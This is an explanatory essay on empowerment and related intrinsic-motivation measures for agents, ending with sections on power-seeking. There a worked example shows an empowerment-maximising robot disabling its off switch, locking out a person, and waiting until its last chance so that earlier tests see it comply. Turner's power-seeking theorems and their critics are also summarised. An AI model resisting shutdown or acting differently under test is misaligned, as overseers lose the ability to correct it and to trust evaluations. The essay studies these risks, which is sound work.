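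The last inequality holds because empowerment is the largest influence that any pattern of behaviour could have, and the person's actual behaviour is one such pattern. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that lets the person respond to events along the way and covers every state she passes through, not only the last.

For the agent with four actions that each work 70% of the time, all four quantities are equal if its four outcomes are its four possible goals. The floor is 2 − 0.881 − 0.475, or 0.64 bits, which is also the agent's empowerment. In most cases, the quantities are not all equal.

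The theorem connects empowerment to preparedness. An agent that can reach any one of four separate goals with certainty must have at least 2 bits of empowerment, so an agent in a state with much less can't be that prepared. But empowerment is only necessary for such preparedness and doesn't guarantee it. The theorem gives no minimum for individual power when empowerment is high, and two examples in the preprint show that there isn't one.

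### Four rooms and seven switches

A person stands in a hall with a board of seven switches and doors to four rooms. Her goal is to enter one of the rooms. She has three steps, and at each step she can try a door, flip one switch or wait. A machine with two settings controls which equipment works. In one setting the switches respond and the doors stay locked, while in the other the doors open and the switches do nothing.

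With the switches on, she has eight distinguishable choices at each step: any of the seven switches, or no change. Three steps give 8³, or 512, possible histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. She cannot enter any room, so her capability for every goal is zero. A person who keeps trying the door she wants also reveals nothing about her goal, since trying any locked door has the same effect.

With the doors working, she can enter any of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. The room she enters fully identifies her goal, which is worth 2 bits. She can now reach every goal with certainty, but a machine that maximised her empowerment would lock the doors.

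The difference grows with the number of steps. Each extra step adds 3 bits to the switchboard's score. At ten steps its score is 30 bits, while the doors' score is log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits.

The result also holds under the original 2005 definition, which considers only the final state and not the whole history. The switchboard allows 64 different patterns after three steps, or 6 bits, while the doors allow five final positions, or 2.32 bits. The example works because the room has more controllable details than the person has goals, which is true of most real surroundings. For example, we care whether a room is clean, but rarely where each speck of dust ends up.

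### Two buttons with their results swapped

In the other example, information stays the same while success disappears. A person has one of two possible goals and presses the button for that goal. Each button delivers its result 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine fails in the same way whichever button she pressed. An observer learns the goal, which is 1 bit of information, from a result and nothing from a failure, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

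Now someone rewires the machine to swap what the two buttons deliver. If the person keeps pressing the same buttons, her success rate falls from 90% to zero. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer her goal whenever the machine works, so goal revelation remains at 0.9 bits. Her empowerment doesn't change either, because the two buttons still have equally distinct effects. The floor calculated from individual power falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, for any number of goals, no measure that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal can guarantee success.

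A defender of empowerment could answer that the person hasn't lost any influence. If she learned about the swap, she could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. Someone who moves into a flat with the hot and cold taps reversed turns the wrong tap once or twice and then adapts. On this view, the rewiring took away only her knowledge of which button to press, so her empowerment should stay the same.

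Whether that answer is good enough depends on whether she gets a second attempt. The case for preparedness began with animals that can't learn from fatal mistakes. An animal that must act correctly the first time gets little help from control it doesn't know how to use. Individual power accounts for this because it is based on a model of what the person would actually do.

### How far the measures agree in random cases

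The two examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran a simulation without either feature. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state a person has eight actions, and each leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve her goal.

Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits. Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of mean empowerment, and the floor averaged 0.274 bits. The order predicted by the theorem held in all 50,000 states. Since the theorem is already proved, this mainly confirms that the code is correct.

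The measures often had different top states. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the floor had the same top state in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the preprint's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Disagreements about the top state were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment.

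Comparing empowerment with the floor is most useful for the question of preparedness, because in this simulation the floor ranks states exactly as individual power does. Their rank correlation was 0.58, so they agreed about 79% of the time on which of two randomly picked states from the same environment was better. Neighbouring measures in the chain agreed more when there were three outcomes and four actions, and less when there were eight outcomes and twelve actions.

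These figures are weak evidence of how often the measures would agree in practice. The simulation covers a single step, with tables of random probabilities and a person who never makes a mistake. It also leaves out pointless switches and swapped buttons, and the authors warn that either one could reduce the agreement to zero. On the other hand, random probabilities make most actions unreliable. If every action had a guaranteed result, empowerment and individual power would be identical in this set-up, so all the disagreement between them comes from this unreliability.

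The work is a preprint, and Heitzig is an author of both this comparison and the measure that fares best in it. According to the preprint's statement on AI tools, the language model Claude drafted the text, derived the mathematics and wrote the code under one author's direction, and other instances of Claude and Google's Gemini checked the mathematics. However, the two examples are small enough to verify by hand, and the theorem combines established results. The preprint does not claim that any of the measures would be a safe objective for an AI system on its own.

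### Replies on behalf of empowerment

The switchboard is useless only if we know that nobody wants to operate the switches. If every possible history is a goal, the switchboard lets the person achieve 512 goals and the doors only 13. Individual power is then 9 bits for the switchboard and 3.70 bits for the doors, the same as empowerment. The measures differ on the hall because the list of goals included four rooms and no switches.

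Counting outcomes is easier to defend if we know nothing about an agent's goals. Foster describes a method due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences a person might have and values a menu by the average utility of its best option. When every possible order of preference is equally likely, this can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count. But we usually know something about an agent's goals. A designer may not know which room a person will want to enter, but still know that the person is more likely to want to enter a room than to want a particular sequence of switches. That knowledge can affect empowerment only through the choice of sensor.

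If the sensor registers only which room the person is in, the switchboard scores zero and the doors score 2.32 bits after three steps. This sensor solves the problem of the switches, but someone must decide which differences are important, which is close to writing a list of goals. It doesn't help with the swapped buttons, because the sensor must still distinguish the two results.

Individual power also depends on the modeller's choices, including how finely the list divides up the goals. Suppose one person can reach only goal A and another can reach only goal B, so both have zero bits of power. If the modeller replaces A with five more specific versions of it, and the first person can achieve whichever version she likes, her power rises to 2.32 bits, although her situation has not changed. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from large language models' general knowledge of human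 goals, but warn that a system's training could produce "convenient" goal sets and world models that make people look more powerful than they are.

The measure also needs a model of how the agent behaves when it pursues each goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, identifies this part of the model as a likely source of wishful thinking. In the swapped-buttons case, a model that wrongly assumed the person knew about the rewiring would put her success rate at 90% when it was actually zero. Empowerment needs only the probabilities that link actions to sensor readings. For a simple robot, these are easier to obtain than a forecast of how a person would pursue every goal she might have.

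Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise, in which each goal counts in proportion to how likely the person is to have it, and those probabilities change with the evidence. This would reduce the effect of dividing one goal into many, because the specific versions would split the original goal's probability among them. But it would require an estimate of what the person wants, which both empowerment and the basic form of individual power were designed to do without.

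## Drives proposed instead of influence

Empowerment is one of several quantities that researchers have proposed to drive agents without a task or reward. Others include surprise, the pace of learning, the predictability of what an agent senses, and the variety of its behaviour. For each, researchers give a different reason why an animal or robot would benefit from pursuing it. Anyone who thinks influence is the best guide to preparedness therefore has to show what it adds to the other measures.

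An example with three rooms illustrates the differences. The agent has four actions in each room, and its sensor registers whatever the room displays. The first room has a screen that flickers at random among eight images, whatever the agent does. The second has four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp and turns off the others. The third is a corridor where nothing changes. The agent's empowerment is 2 bits in the room with the lamps and 0 bits in the other two.

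### Curiosity

The simplest kind of artificial curiosity rewards prediction error. The agent learns a model, f, that forecasts the next reading s′ from the current state s and the action a. Its reward is the size of its mistake:

reward = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

The idea is that a poor forecast marks a place where the agent still has something to learn. However, some forecasts never improve. If the model gives probabilities, we can measure its error in bits. Once the agent has learned all it can, the average error equals H(S′ | s, a), the uncertainty that remains about the next reading. This error is 3 bits at the screen and zero in the other two rooms, so the agent will watch the screen forever. Empowerment avoids the problem by subtracting this uncertainty from the total variety of the readings, which gives 3 − 3 = 0 at the screen.

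Rewarding novelty, meaning rarely visited states, has a similar effect for a while, because the agent has eight images to get used to and only four lamps.

Learning progress rewards the improvement in a forecast instead of the error. Belikov gives a simple version, which compares the model before and after an update:

reward = ‖s′ − f_old(s, a)‖ − ‖s′ − f_new(s, a)‖

This reward depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose a newcomer expects each of the eight images to be equally likely, doesn't know which button lights which lamp, and expects the corridor to stay the same. Its forecasts for the screen are already as good as they can be, so it makes no progress there. If one press is enough to teach it which lamp a button lights, the first press of each button reduces its error for that button from 2 bits to zero. The newcomer therefore goes to the lamps. After four presses, it has nothing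 left to learn in any of the rooms and no reason to prefer one to another.

A related reward, information gain, measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Belikov points out that random events can inflate this reward too. If the agent treats the face of a die as part of the hidden state, it earns about 2.6 bits from every throw of a fair die, however often it has thrown the die before. On the same assumption, it would earn 3 bits from the screen at every step.

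One remedy is to filter out whatever the agent cannot affect. Belikov suggests training a model to infer the agent's actions, as on-policy empowerment does, and calculating surprise only from the features that model uses. The images on the screen carry no information about the agent's actions, so the filter would discard them. This keeps a curious agent away from noise, but it works by testing for control, which is the main ingredient of empowerment.

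### Why empowerment does not replace curiosity

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity rather than a direct competitor. Empowerment ranks states whose dynamics the agent already knows, and it was not designed to make an agent explore.

If the newcomer at the lamps thinks every button is equally likely to light every lamp, it will calculate its empowerment there as zero, the same as in the corridor. Empowerment then gives it no reason to press a button and discover its mistake, but learning progress does. Once it knows the wiring, its learning progress falls to zero, and empowerment gives it a reason to stay.

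An agent that seeks only empowerment may also stop exploring too early. According to Salge and colleagues, such an agent can have high empowerment, and no drive to look further, even if it knows little about its surroundings. Suppose it knows its four lamps well but has never opened a door at the back of the room. It would stay with the lamps even if the door led to a workshop with a hundred tools, unless, as some researchers argue, better beliefs themselves raise empowerment.

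Belikov has a similar worry, which he calls "camping on a toy". An agent could spend its whole life flipping a switch because the switch has many settings and is easy to control. He doubts that a better reward could solve this and suggests changing the environment instead. If the agent's movements become unreliable when its energy is low, its empowerment will fall until it leaves the switch to find food. Belikov proposes this as an experiment and reports no results.

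### Predictive information and homeokinesis

Predictive information is the mutual information between a robot's past and future sensor readings:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

Predictive information is high only when a robot's sensor readings vary and earlier readings help to forecast later ones. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) explains that a robot that always senses the same thing scores poorly because there is too little variety to predict. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, say a robot can raise its score by taking actions that have predictable consequences and produce varied readings. In one case, maximising predictive information led the controller of a noisy oscillator to sweep through all the frequencies available to it.

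The corridor scores zero because its readings never change, and the screen scores zero because each image is independent of the last. At the lamps, the score depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent presses buttons at random, the current lamp gives no clue to the next, and the score is zero. If it presses them in a fixed order, the next lamp can be predicted from the current one, and the score is 2 bits.

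The best score in each room therefore equals the room's empowerment. But an agent driven by predictive information has to keep cycling through the lamps. If it rests, its score falls to zero, although it could still light any lamp it needed. So empowerment describes the resting agent's preparedness better.

Some researchers calculate the predictive information between a robot's actions and its next readings. By that definition, random presses also score 2 bits. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) expects this quantity to rise as a robot learns to behave appropriately in a complex world, but warns that maximising it may not produce such behaviour. The same doubt applies to empowerment, which could be a good measure of success even if maximising it doesn't lead to success.

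Homeokinesis, an older idea from robotics, has the agent act so that its own adaptive model can predict what happens next. Salge and colleagues note that this tends to lead agents into stable, easily predictable places, so designers have to add instability to keep the behaviour interesting. An agent driven only to predict well would avoid the screen. It would choose the corridor until it learned the wiring, and then have no preference between the corridor and the lamps.

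### Active inference

Active inference starts from states that an agent prefers, such as a healthy body temperature. The agent picks actions with low expected free energy, which has two parts. Risk is the gap between the states the agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unclear its observations will be. For a single step:

G(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log [p(s′ | a) / p*(s′)] + average H(o′ | s′)

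Here p* is the distribution of preferred states, and o′ is the next observation. The rationale is that a living thing has to stay within certain limits, which is easier when it can tell what state it is in.

To apply the formula to the rooms, we need to choose the agent's preferences. The choice that assumes the least is to prefer all states equally. We also have to decide whether the flickering images are different states of the world or noise in the agent's view of a single state, and the two interpretations give opposite results.

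If every image is a separate state, there are 13 states: eight images, four lamps and one corridor. Pressing a button leads to one known state, so its risk is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, and the corridor has the same risk. The screen's risk is 0.70 bits because it spreads the agent's expectations over eight states, which is closer to the even preference. Nothing is ambiguous, so the agent chooses the screen.

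If the images are noise, there are six states, and the risk in every room is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The screen now adds 3 bits of ambiguity, so the agent avoids it and is indifferent between the lamps and the corridor.

An agent that prefers all states equally never favours the lamps, because the formula scores each action separately and gives no credit for having a choice of four. It will go to the lamps if it wants one of them lit. For example, if it gives a probability of one half to the third lamp and divides the rest evenly among the other 12 states, pressing the third button has the lowest and therefore best score, 1 bit, compared with 1.58 for the screen and 4.58 for the corridor. Active inference therefore suits an agent whose needs we can write down, but is less useful for measuring readiness for needs we can't.

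### Causal entropic forces

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from keeping as many futures as possible open. They expressed this as a physical force that pushes a system towards states with more available paths:

F = T ∇S

The force is T∇S, where S is the entropy of the paths the system could take over a fixed period, ∇S points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the force's strength. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that the principle treats every available path as equally probable. In simulations, the force made simple systems behave in ways that appeared intelligent. Salge and colleagues describe it as a simpler "proto-empowerment" that might one day connect empowerment to physics.

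Counting paths does not distinguish futures the agent can choose from futures that just happen. Over one step there are eight paths at the screen, four at the lamps and one in the corridor, which gives 3, 2 and 0 bits. The force therefore pushes the agent towards the screen.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more basic objection. Suppose a particle receives a random kick at each step, and the kicks have the same distribution everywhere. Each step then adds the same amount of uncertainty wherever the particle starts, so the entropy of its paths is the same at every starting point. Because the entropy doesn't rise in any direction, the force is zero. Kappen proves this for discrete time steps. He argues that in continuous time the entropy depends on a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify. The objection doesn't apply to the three rooms, because the amount of randomness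 differs between them, but it shows that the force responds to differences in noise.

### The maximum occupancy principle

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, in which an agent's goal is to keep moving in as many different ways as possible, and food matters because a starving agent can't move. Most accounts of intrinsic motivation instead treat curiosity and play as ways to gain more food or other rewards in the long run. Rubén Moreno-Bote, a neuroscientist at Pompeu Fabra University, is one of the principle's main proponents.

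The agent maximises a discounted sum of two entropies:

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)]

H(A | s) measures how varied the agent's actions are in state s, and H(S′ | s, a) measures how unpredictable the next state is after action a. The weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 set how much each counts, and γ discounts later steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue for entropy from three conditions on a measure of occupancy: a rare path should add more than a common one, the measure should change smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path should equal the sum of the occupancies of its parts. They prove that only this kind of entropy meets all three.

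In simulations, the principle produced behaviour that looks both playful and purposeful. In one, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse would tease the cat, lead it around an obstacle and then slip away to eat. It circled clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in about 90% of its circuits.

This drive has a weakness in the three rooms, where no choice of weights makes the agent prefer the lamps. An agent that uses its four actions equally often has 2 bits of action entropy in every room, including the corridor, where none of the actions does anything. It is therefore indifferent among the rooms when β is zero. When β is above zero, it prefers the screen, whose randomness adds up to 3 bits more.

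Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a version of the screen problem in a grid of four rooms, each containing food. In one room, the agent jumped to a random neighbouring cell at every step. Raising β drew the agent into this noisy room. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food while moving at random. So the need to eat can counteract the attraction of noise, but only where the noise interferes with eating.

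The corridor problem also affects how the principle explains survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat death as a state with only one action, "stay", so it offers no variety and the agent avoids it. If the modeller instead gave the dead agent four actions that did nothing, an agent with β at zero would have no reason to avoid dying. Empowerment is zero in both cases because it counts effects, not actions. Dancing in an empty corridor leaves an agent no readier for a future demand than standing still, though a defender could reply that it is a good way to occupy oneself, since the principle treats movement as an end in itself.

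The table gives the scores in bits for one step in each room. Lower is better for expected free energy, and the agent has no preference among states. The maximum occupancy scores use α = 1.

| Drive and assumption | Screen | Lamps | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction error, after learning | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress, first press of a button | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Learning progress, after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
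| Predictive information, best behaviour | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected free energy, images as states | 0.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Expected free energy, images as noise | 5.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Causal entropy | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The rooms favour empowerment because they separate variety from control and leave out everything else, including food, danger and trade-offs.

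### Two food sources on a grid

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) compares simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy. It uses one unit per step, gains 15 when it lands on a full source, and dies when its energy reaches zero.

The agent can see whether a source is full only when standing at it. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. Between visits, the agent keeps a running estimate of the probability that each source is full.

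The maximum occupancy agent, with β at zero, ranged widely. It visited both food sources in 94% of its runs and spent 26% of its time standing on one of them. It wandered when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less.

The active inference agent's behaviour depended on a setting, d, that controls how strictly it picks the action with the lowest expected free energy. With d at 0.5, it explored most of the grid and survived for an average of 539 steps. With d at 10, it spent 99.8% of its time at one source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps.

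For a fairer comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote looked at the setting of 0.8, where the active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and varied its choices about as much. The maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. It also spent 42% of its time at least two steps from food, while the active inference agent spent 22%.

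The empowerment agent went to one source and explored only the area around it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that it behaved much like the active inference agent, but they give little numerical detail. Its horizon was five steps and the sources are eight moves apart, so from one source it couldn't take the other into account. The two other agents planned about 100 steps ahead. A ten-step horizon would have covered the distance, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote thought it would take too much computation. The result is therefore better evidence of how much computation empowerment requires than of how an empowerment agent with a longer horizon would behave.

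Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also had to set a penalty for dying for the active inference agent. The agent's stated preferences implied a penalty of about 1,382, but the researchers used 100 because at the higher figure the agent hardly moved, although it lived longer. The lower penalty made the agent more adventurous, which probably narrowed the gap in exploration.

Moreno-Bote helped to develop the maximum occupancy principle, which is meant to produce results like these trips and spread across the grid. It is less clear whether they amount to preparedness. Roaming might help an agent keep track of both sources, but here what it learns is soon out of date. A source that is full when the agent leaves has only a 51% chance of being full eight steps later. The experiment also didn't give the agents any new task, which would have tested readiness more directly.

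Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats active inference and maximum occupancy as ways of maximising entropy under constraints. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote see the main difference between them as the source of the constraint that keeps the agent alive. The constraint is a stated preference in active inference, while in maximum occupancy it follows from how the modeller represents death.

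### Plasticity

All these drives concern what an agent does or what happens to it. An agent also has to respond to what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the influence that an agent's observations have on its actions:

plasticity = max I(O → A)

The arrow stands for directed information, here from observations to actions. The maximum is over the environments the modeller considers, which may be only one. An agent has no plasticity if it always does the same thing or follows a plan fixed in advance.

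Plasticity is defined as empowerment with the agent and its environment exchanged. Each sends signals to the other and receives signals back, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Each player is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. If Alice has more chips, she can make more bets, which gives Bob more to react to.

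At the screen, an agent could assign two images to each of its four actions and take the action assigned to whichever image appears. Its plasticity would then be 2 bits per step, the most the room allows. At the lamps and in the corridor, its plasticity would be zero however it behaved. Empowerment is instead 2 bits at the lamps and zero in the other two rooms.

The agent has no plasticity at the lamps, even though it can learn the wiring there. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their definition gives zero in every deterministic environment, because nothing the agent observes could have been different. The result changes if we suppose that someone connected the buttons to the lamps at random. There are 24 possible wirings, so the agent has log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits, to learn, and it can act on what it learns.

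### The tension between plasticity and empowerment

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize both its plasticity and its empowerment over the same period. Their sum can't exceed the amount of information that the agent's actions or its observations could carry in that time, whichever is smaller.

Suppose an intercom in the lamp room names a lamp at random before each press. If the agent always lights that lamp, it has 2 bits of plasticity, because its actions reflect 2 bits of what it heard. Its empowerment by this measure is zero, because anyone who had listened to the intercom would know which lamp was coming. If it ignores the intercom and presses at random, it has 2 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. If the intercom narrows the choice to two lamps and the agent picks between them at random, it has 1 bit of each. Four actions can carry only 2 bits per press, and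 the agent has to divide them between responding to the intercom and making its own choices.

The limit applies to a single agent with a fixed way of behaving, so it restricts the influence the agent actually exerts, not its potential empowerment. The agent that obeys the intercom still has 2 bits of potential empowerment, because it could press any of the buttons. Abel and colleagues add that the tension may disappear when the periods differ, so an agent could learn first and then act on what it had learned.

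Preparedness appears to require both listening and working buttons. If the agent has to meet the intercom's requests, an agent that ignores them will light the right lamp 25% of the time, and one that listens but is stuck in the corridor will never light it. Only an agent with both can succeed every time, and the theorem doesn't rule out such an agent. The argument for empowerment focuses on the buttons because it concerns the time before a goal is known. Once the goal arrives, the agent also has to notice it, whether it comes through an intercom or as hunger.

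More plasticity is not always better, though. An agent that copies the flickering screen has as much plasticity as its four actions allow, and a poker player who falls for every bluff is also highly plastic. To be prepared, an agent must respond to the right things in the right way. Measuring that requires some account of the agent's goals, as individual power also does.

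## The objection that a drive for influence seeks power

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death, and they count it in the measure's favour that maximising empowerment makes an agent avoid dying. The same drive is a hazard in a machine that its owners may need to switch off. An agent that values influence for itself has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, to collect resources nobody needs it to have, and to restrict people whose actions interfere with its own.

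All three reasons arise even in the room with four lamps, where a robot has 2 bits of empowerment. A fifth lamp would raise this to 2.32 bits, whether or not anyone wants more light. If a person overrides half of the robot's presses by lighting a lamp at random, the robot's empowerment falls to 0.45 bits, and it could get back to 2 bits by locking her out. Switching the robot off would reduce its empowerment to zero.

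### A robot and its off switch

Suppose a technician may switch the robot off, and the robot can use one action to disable the switch. While the robot is running, it has 2 bits of empowerment at any horizon, because its sensor registers only the last lamp it lit. Once the robot is off, every sensor reading is the same, so it has 0 bits.

If the technician will press the switch during the next step with probability p, the greedy rule compares two scores:

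leave the switch: 2 × (1 − p)

disable the switch: 2

The robot disables the switch for any p above zero, whatever the technician's reasons. But if disabling the switch also breaks a lamp, the robot keeps only log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so it disables the switch only when p is above about 21%.

The horizon matters when shutdown may come later. Suppose the robot is beside the switch only now, and at each later step the technician has a 1% chance of pressing it. After n steps, the sensor reading carries 2 bits about the robot's choice if the robot is still running and none if the robot is off. Leaving the switch alone therefore gives the robot 2 × 0.99ⁿ bits.

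| Horizon (steps) | Leave the switch (bits) | Disable it (bits) | Disable it and lose a lamp (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 24 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 1.58 |

The robot disables the switch at every horizon if it loses nothing by doing so. If it would lose a lamp, it disables the switch only at horizons of 24 steps or more.

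When the technician comes at a known time, the shutdown affects the scores only if the horizon extends past that time. Suppose the robot will take nine more actions after this one before she presses the switch. Leaving the switch and disabling it both score 2 bits at a horizon of nine steps or fewer, but leaving it scores zero at ten or more.

The robot behaves differently if it can disable the switch at any time. It can then also bring about a fifth reading, "off", by leaving the switch alone. With a horizon of ten steps, a working switch gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, compared with 2 bits after it disables the switch. The greedy robot therefore disables the switch at its last chance, because waiting one more step would bring its score to zero. Someone who tested the robot earlier would see it leave the switch alone.

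### Power as a means to other goals

An agent may also seek influence as a means to another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying in operation, serve so many goals that a wide range of agents would pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for Markov decision processes, models made up of states, actions and the probabilities that link them.

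They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function, R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from state s onwards. Power is an average over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction keeps the result finite as the discount γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that can light any of four lamps and keep it lit has a power of 4/5, the average of the highest of four such numbers. A robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can be in.

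Turner and colleagues think this measure suits such models better than empowerment does. It uses the agent's discount rate instead of an arbitrary horizon, and it counts control over intermediate states as well as the final one.

Their main theorem concerns what agents with ordinary goals would do. Suppose the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, and must either accept shutdown or disable the switch. It can end up in one of five lasting states, either off or with one of the four lamps lit. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to these states. "Off" gets the highest reward in 24 of them, so disabling the switch is optimal in the other 96.

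The proof works for any starting rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for the first lamp makes disabling the switch optimal. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on. So at least half of the assignments that favour one side favour staying on, which is what "tend to" means in the title.

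The argument requires a symmetry in the environment. The lasting outcomes available after one action must include a copy of those available after the other, and the two sets must not overlap. Shutdown often meets this condition because it leads to a single state that the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal in the long run to avoid dying immediately, although most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

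The tendency also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. In the main example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, an agent that cares only about the next state is equally likely to go either way if all states draw their rewards from the same distribution.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument beyond optimal agents to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. It also covers other procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings.

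### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much follows from such results. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that the argument for an existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

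The theorems count every reward function as equally important, even though designers don't pick them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write good ones, but suspect that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. The symmetry condition can also fail when randomness affects parts of the environment unevenly. One result on keeping options open doesn't apply when the agent can return to its starting point after taking the more restrictive action, so it leaves out many reversible choices.

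The theorems also don't show that an agent would take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long-term goals would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They add their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Influence as an end

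An agent that wants influence for the sake of something else will stop seeking it when it no longer helps. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with three possible lasting outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of those three. The state with three outcomes has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going there is optimal with a probability of only one third, because for other goals it is a detour. An agent that maximised empowerment over a long enough horizon would take the detour every time, since three outcomes give it 1.58 bits of empowerment and two give it 1 bit.

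The same difference appears with the off switch. A designer who wants a robot to accept shutdown can choose one of the 24 reward assignments that make shutdown optimal. But if the robot's only objective is empowerment, no such assignment exists, because shutdown always scores zero.

Thorstad questions the step from having some goal or other to seeking power. His criticisms don't answer the objection to empowerment as a sole objective, because that objection doesn't depend on this step when influence is already the goal.

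However, influence in this sense has an upper limit. A sensor with four possible readings allows at most 2 bits, and a robot that already controls its lamps perfectly gains nothing from a second roomful that it can't sense. The local power station would matter to the robot only through its effect on the robot's own lamps. The objection is therefore stronger for resisting shutdown than for hoarding resources, although a robot that expected power cuts could have a reason to take over the power station.

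### When several agents seek influence

Two people stand at opposite ends of a staircase, each with a switch for the same light. If one leaves her switch alone, the other has full control of the light, which is 1 bit of empowerment. If she flips it at random, the other has none. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012) analysed this case in abstract form in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. Together, the two people can convey at most 1 bit through the light, so any part of it that one controls is unavailable to the other.

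If each tries to maximise her own influence and treats the other's actions as noise, flipping the switch half the time is a best response to whatever the other does. But once one of them does this, the other has no influence. So in every Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only her own behaviour, at least one person has zero bits of influence. If both flip at random, both have zero. With a shared signal, such as a clock, they could take turns and average half a bit each.

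Agents don't always have to compete for influence. Capdepuy and colleagues also describe channels in which each agent affects a separate part of the world, as when two people each control their own lamp. Neither agent's influence then reduces the other's, and they gain nothing by coordinating.

In other cases coordination increases the total. Suppose two agents can each put one weight or none on a scale, which then shows 0, 1 or 2. If they choose independently, the scale can convey at most 1.5 bits about their choices, because a reading of 1 comes up half the time. If they coordinate so that all three readings are equally likely, it conveys log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The gain of 0.085 bits is slightly larger than the 0.082 bits of information that their choices share.

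A small change in what agents can do may decide whether they interfere with each other. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents side by side on a line, where they couldn't occupy the same square. When each could only move left or right, their total empowerment was 2 bits with or without coordination. When they could also stay still, coordination raised the total from 2.5 to about 2.58 bits. Coordination no longer helped if they started with two empty squares between them, because they couldn't collide.

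Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents with such drives to coordinate spontaneously or to move to places where they don't interfere with each other. Their calculations cover a single step, with agents that sense everything, so they show that coordination can benefit agents but not that agents would discover how to coordinate.

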